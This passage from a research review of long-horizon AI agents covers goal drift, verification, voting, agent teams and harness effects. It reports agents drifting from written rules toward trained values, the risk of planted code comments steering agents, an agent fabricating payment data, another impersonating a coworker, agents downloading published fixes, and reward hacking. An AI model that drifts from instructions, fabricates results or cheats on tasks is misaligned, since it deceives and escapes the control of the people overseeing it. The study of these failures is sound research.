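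These results matter for any system in which one model continues another's work. Menon and colleagues did not test a context reset at the handover. A reset would remove the old pattern of behaviour, but the files might still reflect the earlier agent's choices.

### Switching, reversal and obedience

An agent should also be able to change its goal when its operator does. To test this, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, it consistently kept maximising profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

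Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that give the most weight to their system prompt are also the steadiest. They told agents to pursue profit in the system prompt, then to lower emissions in a user message. The table compares the results with those of the inherited-drift and reversal tests.

| Model | After taking over a drifting run | After the system prompt changed | When the user contradicted the system prompt |
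|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Identified the goal but followed it incompletely | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Drifted further | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Did not switch | Followed the system prompt more than any non-GPT model |

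Obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of the other results. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT models in obedience, yet it inherited drift and failed to switch. A short test of conflicting instructions would therefore not show whether an agent will keep its goal over a long run.

Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital simulation, in which agents ordered a queue of emergency patients. The agents were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models resisted this pressure for 45 steps, though their scores fluctuated more than in the trading simulation. They also recovered better from GPT-4o mini's drift, with only Qwen3-235B still noticeably affected in the basic version. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. The score counts treating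 the sickest patient first as drift, so a low score indicates obedience rather than good behaviour.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) finds that agents do worse when users revise or withdraw requests, and that longer conversations explain only part of the drop. Agents often correctly left out a goal the user had deleted, but in a test of tool use they commonly put a replacement value in the wrong place, which means they had accepted the new goal but carried it out badly.

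Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, kept the goal the same and secretly changed which group of tools worked. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of its turns, largely by calling several groups of tools at once, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%. These results concern agents' working habits, so they do not show whether GPT-5.5 would keep or inherit a goal.

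### Drift towards values from training

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports much more drift when the competing goal matched a value the model had probably learned in training. The agents handled 12 programming requests in a row under a rule in the system prompt. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, but the code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. It drifted little when the rule required the check and the comments opposed it.

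A second measure helps distinguish a changed aim from a loss of competence. A program detected the violations from the code, and another language model judged whether the agent had explicitly planned them. In the security-check experiment, the planned violations also rose from 0% to 100%. In another experiment without pressure, the program found more violations over time but the judge found no sign of planning, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were simply failing to follow the rule.

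Some of this drift might be reasonable. Some comments looked like legal notices or warnings from security staff, and an employee who read one might well ask whether the rule still applied. But agents can also drift towards being less cautious. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from a rule that protected users' privacy when comments argued that the full data would be more useful.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

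If an agent fails a long task because it has a wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running the same model on the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

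Suppose an agent must write code that passes a test, and each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the agent passes in 4 of 10 runs, its average squared error is 0.6. Its average score of 0.4 is 0.6 below the target, so the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is the remaining 0.24. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%. If the agent fails all ten runs, error-incoherence is zero.

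Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on programming and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were still less consistent.

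Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

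*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects to this measure on the grounds that a consistent error can come from a lack of ability as easily as from a wrong goal. The agent that failed all ten runs may have been unable to write the code. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeeded or all failed. The measure would count the consistent failures as bias, although nothing suggests that those agents had the wrong goal.

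RobertM also objects that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how large the error is, so a very capable model with tiny errors could have high error-incoherence and still be dangerous. In the comments, one of the paper's authors replied that high variance would still be reassuring, because a wrong goal would then be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model and over time. In another reply, the authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing term and that they had overstated some of the implications for safety.

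Comparing longer and shorter attempts may not settle the matter either. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that long reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, in which case the greater variety would come from the questions rather than the models. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

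The main limitation of error-incoherence as a measure of goal drift is that it compares separate runs, while drift happens within a single run. In Menon and colleagues' reversal test, agents almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly. If a model followed the wrong goal in half of its runs, its error-incoherence would be 50%, even though it pursued one goal throughout each run. Inconsistent failures across runs therefore do not rule out that a model steadily pursued the wrong goal in a particular run.

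### Two readings for safety

Drift makes an agent unreliable, and other people can exploit it. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can add comments to a codebase could invent security concerns to steer an agent away from its instructions. Checking that the agent complies at the start would not reveal the problem. Drift is also hard to notice while it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Arike and colleagues raise a longer-term concern that an advanced agent could adopt a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent goal.

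Steadiness can be dangerous because it also helps an agent pursue a bad goal. Menon and colleagues argue that the risks from deception and manipulation are currently limited because agents can't pursue goals steadily over long contexts. An agent with a hidden aim would have to keep pursuing and hiding it for the whole task. They add that an agent that resists drift may also lack corrigibility, meaning it may not accept correction from the people responsible for it.

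Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their argument does not cover goals that developers train for by mistake. As a model gets better at its training objective, its variance shrinks and its average behaviour moves closer to that objective. Any difference between the objective and what the developers wanted remains, and it comes to dominate the error. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more attention to badly specified goals and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.

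An agent can hold its goal against pressure from its surroundings and still give it up when its operator changes the instructions, so whether a steadier agent is harder to correct depends partly on how people try to correct it. In the trading simulation, GPT-5.1 resisted both pressure and inherited drift, yet it switched goals promptly when the researchers edited its system prompt. Qwen3-235B was worse at both switching goals and resisting inherited drift.

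This was an easy case, however, because both goals came from the prompt and the researchers could replace the text. A goal that a model acquired in training would remain after such an edit. GPT-5 mini also switched goals reliably in the trading simulation, but it eventually broke its written instructions in every run of Saebo and colleagues' experiment, where the competing value probably came from training.

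## Checking work and dividing it among agents

An agent that keeps its goal can still fail because of an early mistake it never fixed. An agent that repairs most of its errors can handle much longer tasks, according to the step formula. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

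Dividing the work can also control errors, because small pieces are easier to check and separate agents can check one another's work. But each division adds a handover, where part of the goal can get lost.

### When a check helps and when it does harm

A check sometimes flags correct work, and the agent may then break it while trying to fix it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula that includes this risk. Let p be the chance that a step is correct before the check. The check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent fixes a share r of those. It also wrongly flags a share f of the correct steps, and the agent breaks a share b of those. The chance that the step is correct afterwards is:

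p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a check catches half of its errors, of which the agent fixes 80%. With no false alarms, accuracy per step rises to 99.4%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 55%. Now suppose the check also flags 5% of the correct steps and the agent breaks a tenth of those. Accuracy falls to 98.9% and the chance of completing 100 steps falls to 33%, which is worse than with no check. Correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms can add more errors than the check removes. This ratio grows as the agent becomes more accurate, so a more accurate agent needs a check with a lower rate of false alarms.

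### Models that recheck their own work

The simplest check is to ask the model to recheck its answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. It measured how much more often answers accepted by a checking model were right than answers overall. For example, if a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

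Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. The gains from self-checking may be small partly because newer models already check themselves as they work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models. None of the models tested had more than 72 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

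Whether a model catches an error seems to depend partly on whose work it is reading. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Tsui that models can correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own output. The paper adds that training can improve self-correction. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares models with people revising their work and concludes that a model asked to revise without new information mostly just generates another answer.

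Agents often overlook their mistakes even though they receive new information as they work. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 simulated desktop tasks. Human annotators identified the step that caused each failure. The researchers then restored the computer to its state right after that step, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue.

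Without a hint, GPT 5.5 noticed something was wrong in 38% of these attempts and completed the task in 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed in 33% and completed the task in 24%. These figures probably understate how often the models recover in general, because the sample contains only errors they had already failed to fix once.

The errors were hard to notice because the screen usually still looked plausible. Half went unnoticed for at least 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the end of the run. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and invented the charges. The false figures ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong.

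Hu and colleagues also found that telling an agent where the error had occurred raised recovery by up to 20 points, nearly three times the gain from telling it only that an error existed. The harness showed each agent its last 20 screenshots, and no agent recovered without a hint when it took over a task 25 steps after the error. When the problem spread from one application to another, agents went back to the original application in only a third of attempts. Training a smaller model on examples of recovery raised its success rate by about ten points, but it still struggled when the error was 20 or more steps back.

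Allowing more checks helps only a little. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds long tasks by combining shorter ones, allowing seven further checks instead of three raised recovery from 84.4% to 87.9% at the 64K workload size and from 69.6% to 73.0% at the 1M size. The gap between the two sizes stayed at about 15 points.

### Tests, tools and evidence that nobody uses

An outside check can supply facts that the model did not produce itself. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares self-correction with outside or stronger feedback on arithmetic, planning and programming. Self-correction often made results worse, while outside or stronger feedback improved them in every comparison. Some of these results come from models as old as GPT-4.

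Dastidar measured the effect of an outside check in an AI business analyst sold by the company Leni. The model writes spreadsheet formulas but doesn't receive their results. The harness therefore recalculates the edited spreadsheet in LibreOffice, and a small model compares the new values with the instructions. On 400 tasks, this check caught about a fifth of the faulty spreadsheets. The agent fixed about three quarters of those and broke no correct ones. As a result, six more tasks succeeded, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

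In a preliminary test, the model that had written the formulas also made the comparison, and results improved on only two tasks. Dastidar takes this to suggest that the checker should be independent. However, Leni had trained the small model specifically to compare spreadsheets, which could also explain the difference. The company was also evaluating its own product.

A test protects only what it measures, which is why the library migration needs a separate comparison of the public interface.

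Agents must also act on what a check or observation reveals. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information.

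Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker and waited for 81 turns. It had still not downloaded the code when the run ended.

Restoring the agent's own state to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do use such evidence.

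### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined checking with extreme division of the work. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle alone failed beyond five or six disks.

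Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a fixed strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with its move and the new position of the disks, which the harness passed to the next call.

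For each move, the harness collected replies and counted identical ones as votes until one answer led by k votes. With k = 3, the first three replies settle the move if they match. If one of the first four replies is wrong, the right answer leads by only two and needs another vote.

Suppose each reply is correct with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong replies agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability:

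1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula follows from a symmetry. Whenever the right answer wins, it has k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. Since every sequence in which the right answer wins pairs with one in which the wrong answer wins, the odds of a wrong result against a right one are also ((1 − p)/p)^k.

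For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the factor is (0.01/0.99)³, or about 0.00000103. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from one reply in 100 to about one move in 970,000. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves in this puzzle right is still only 34%. Raising k to 4 increases it to 98.9%. The table shows the chance of a perfect run for other values.

| Lead required (k) | 90% of replies correct | 99% correct | 99.9% correct |
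|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Without voting, a model would have to make no more than about one error in 20 million replies to have a 95% chance of a perfect run. The lead in votes that an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a lead of 4 is enough for a million steps and a lead of 6 for a billion.

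Voting works this well only if each call does only a small part of the task. If a model with 99% accuracy per move wrote out 1,000 moves in one reply, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the harness would need an enormous number of replies before enough matched.

### The actual run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, with k = 3, which they had calculated was the smallest lead that gave at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, a lead of 3 is enough only if the error rate is below about 0.36% per reply. In the run, roughly 0.1% of replies up to about 700 tokens long were wrong, compared with about 10% of longer ones.

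The harness discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, then queried the model again. The researchers had noticed that a confused model tended to write long replies and make formatting mistakes, so they treated both as warning signs.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With at least three replies per move, this took more than 3.1 million calls. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models tested, saving thousands of dollars, though it was neither the cheapest per token nor the most accurate. A stronger model would have made slightly fewer errors, but its higher price per call outweighed that advantage over millions of calls.

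### What the voting method depends on

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake on a particular step more than half the time, voting makes the result worse. For example, if 40% of replies are correct and the rest all make the same mistake, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with k = 3.

Errors in the puzzle were nearly, but not completely, independent. In a preliminary test, the model attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, when the harness accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors had been independent. Discarding long or badly formatted replies removed some of these shared errors.

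One move took 18 votes. In sample replies for that move, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and proposed putting disk 13 on disk 2, which is illegal. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move without a vote.

The puzzle also left out much of what makes long tasks difficult. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, so the model didn't have to plan. Each prompt contained the full position, so the model didn't have to remember anything or work out which facts still mattered. The result shows that models can reliably carry out a known procedure for a million steps, but it doesn't show that they can find such a procedure themselves.

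In ordinary work, correct answers rarely match exactly. Two agents in the library migration could convert the same file correctly but write different code. The team could accept any version that passes the tests, but then the tests would be checking the work instead of the vote. Voting also cannot supply missing information. If the prompt omits the rule against changing the public interface, every copy of the model may make the same forbidden change.

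A preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues began to remove one of these limits. GPT-4.1 mini divided multiplication problems into smaller parts itself and voted on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. These problems still have exact answers, so the experiment does not show how voting would work on open-ended tasks.

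### Teams on parallel and sequential work

Agent teams usually split up a job rather than vote on each step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and the harness joins their results without comparing them. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, the agents debate with one another. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the agents can also message each other directly.

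The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The table shows how much the best and worst team designs on each benchmark changed average success relative to a single agent.

| Type of work | Single agent's success | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
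| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams performed almost exactly as well as single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%, but the differences between tasks were far larger. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. These parts were nearly independent, so each agent could explore its own in more depth.

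The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each action depended on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, the extra messages left less of it for useful work.

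An orchestrator that checks results can limit the damage from dividing work. Across all benchmarks, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for centralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, where the factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Counting failed tasks directly gives error rates for teams that are only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

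Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to improve. But this shouldn't be treated as a firm rule, since a centralised team did 19% worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where single agents were well below that threshold. The statistical evidence for the effect is also weaker when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Whether the parts of a task can be done independently seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

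The tasks were also fairly short, and single agents averaged about seven turns on them. On a job lasting days, which the experiment did not test, separate agents might have a further advantage because each would need to keep only its own part of the work in context.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied larger teams of coding agents that build applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though total use kept rising as the team grew. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, because splitting a fixed amount of work among more agents reduces the work per agent whether or not the software improves.

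### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also neglect a goal that each of its members would have pursued alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases in the test group meant treating at least 27 of its 100 patients, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

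In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by the team than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

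More capable models did not always have a larger gap. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, would not show how a team will behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. The coders concentrated on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer missed cases. When they did find some, they were less likely to try to fix the program and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

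A statistical analysis supports this explanation for the sepsis task. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. However, the language model that judged these behaviours had access to each run's final result. This may have influenced its judgements, though it had to support them with quotations. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

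The researchers had coders review one another's work, asked reviewers to focus on safety, added a group chat and told every coder to take responsibility for the whole system, but none of these obvious remedies worked reliably. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Across the models, having a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team.

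The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with written safety requirements that the manager shared with all the coders. This raised the share by 32 points. The written requirements did not make agents test more, so they probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious. The combination also did best on the news recommender, although Opus 4.6 teams using it were still about 8 points below a single agent.

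In separate tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. All the experiments used Claude models and used the single agent's choice as the standard for correctness, although a team that missed more sepsis cases was still pursuing its other stated goal of saving money.

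### What to divide in the library migration

Most of the sixty files in the migration could go to separate agents, because converting one rarely affects another. But one agent should first convert and test the functions that many files share, or several agents may make incompatible changes to them.

The assignments need checking as well as the finished code. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault arose during set-up, in the messages, roles or delegated tasks the agents used to coordinate. A manager in the migration might tell a coder to "convert this file and make its tests pass" without mentioning the public interface. The coder could follow that instruction exactly and still break the team's rule. Sending each coder the original request with its assignment would prevent this.

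One agent should also be responsible for the finished library, with permission to change any file and a duty to compare the library's interface with the original. If one coder renames a public function and another updates the code that calls it, both files will pass their tests and neither coder will have a reason to look further. The agent responsible for the library would find the missing name when it compared the interfaces.

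## How much lies in the model and how much in the harness

The harness includes notes, checks and an agent responsible for the whole job, and the same model may do better or worse in a different harness. The obvious experiment is to change the harness while keeping the model fixed, then do the reverse. Published results rarely allow this comparison. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) chose nine benchmarks for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that earlier work had run four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same harness on only two of them.

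When researchers swap one model or harness for another, they measure how much the agent's performance changes, so the result depends on how different the alternatives are. They can't divide the agent's ability into fixed percentages, because the agent needs both a model to choose actions and a harness to carry them out.

### What differs between harnesses

METR runs most of its evaluations in two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the plain agent loop. Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy before other copies propose and rate actions. OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code has a simple main loop but can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code have much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and their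 developers have optimised both products for their own models.

Harnesses also differ in how much text they send the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Claude Code starts each prompt with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history automatically, while mini-SWE-agent never shortens it and gives the model only a command line.

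### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR tested whether the specialised products Claude Code and Codex gave models a longer time horizon than the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. It recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

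Time horizon estimates are imprecise, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate difference. METR's researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. At the latest growth rate, the time horizon of new models doubles in under four months.

The comparison was demanding because it matched each product against the general harness that seemed to suit its model better. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Token limits probably did not decide the outcome, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

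People usually supervise Codex and Claude Code, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering more help, although no user was there to respond. METR also considered its versions of both products slightly rough and thought that telling agents not to give up early might moderately improve performance.

### Success rates on programming tasks

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) also found small differences in success between harnesses. The study ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap between harnesses for the same model was eight percentage points, or four tasks.

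The harness had a clearer effect on how agents failed. Goose tended to stop when the agent was stuck, while agents in OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. A user has to check more carefully for the second kind of failure, even if the success rates are equal.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the eight-point gap could have been luck. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses on real problems from open-source software, and also reran agents with nothing changed to account for chance. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had downloaded the published fix.

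On the 45 hardest tasks, which take people at least an hour, rerunning the same agent changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks four of the models solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
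| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

No harness was consistently best, but the choice of harness mattered with some models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on these tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on a larger set of mostly easier tasks.

A minor design choice may explain much of that deficit. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could account for the improvement.

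### Differences in cost

Vats and Golev found a far larger difference in tokens per solved task, which is the total number of tokens an agent used, including on tasks it failed, divided by the number of tasks it solved. With Qwen as the model, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, about 40 times as many.

Part of this gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure works out to roughly 13,000 tokens per task, or about 750 per turn over 18 turns. Even mini-SWE-agent sends more than that in instructions alone, so Goose's count probably omits much of the text it resends. Vats and Golev acknowledge these differences but consider the ratio robust.

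Liu and Han calculated costs from token counts and list prices. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to four times as much. A short prompt did not guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it use the most tokens.

An analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard appears to contradict the finding that models matter more. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined 18 models on benchmarks that included programming, web browsing and scientific work. In simplified form, they fitted:

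ln( A / (1 − A) ) = a + b × ln(cost) + benchmark effect + model or harness effect

Cost and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variance in accuracy. Adding the harness improved the fit more than adding the AI model did. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

This result concerns accuracy at a given cost. Stronger models often cost more to run, so including cost in the formula can understate the model's contribution. The harnesses also differed more than Liu and Han's three programming products did, since most were specialised for one benchmark and the main alternative was a single general design. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised harnesses may not work as well elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues had already excluded one from their analysis because leaked data had invalidated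 its results.

### Tasks where the harness matters more

Harnesses have made a larger difference on GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a plain loop and 84% in a harness with separate planning, acting and rating roles. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault.

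The plain loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap doesn't measure the value of planning alone. A third harness planned once and then followed the plan, using the same tools as the harness with separate roles. In Starace's statistical analysis, these two harnesses helped Opus by a similar amount, which is consistent with the tools causing much of the gap.

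*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the value of basic tools separately from that of additional structure. Its agents built machine learning systems for tasks from past competitions. In the most limited version, the model wrote a complete program in one reply, and the harness ran it and returned any errors. Letting the model explore files and run commands itself improved results more than any other change. Adding different ways to search through possible solutions made no statistically significant difference.

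They then gave the model one continuous 24-hour session with a few simple tools. This setup did at least as well as the specialised harnesses with every frontier model they tested. With GLM 5.2, it won medals on 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 47.1% for the best alternative. Resending the session's growing history brought the model's estimated cost to $12.12 per run, while one specialised harness cost $1.95.

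These results conflict less when we consider what each harness provides. Switching between harnesses that all provide a command line, files and enough context usually changes success only slightly, though costs can differer several-fold. A harness matters much more when it supplies something the model otherwise lacks. For instance, in the student simulation described earlier, a searchable history nearly tripled the same model's success on tasks that required recalling information from much earlier.

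### Learning from a reward at the end

Training can also give the model abilities that a harness would otherwise have to supply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most tasks give a reward only at the end, so it is hard to tell which actions contributed to it.

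A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. In its standard form, an attempt with reward r gets the following score, called its advantage:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

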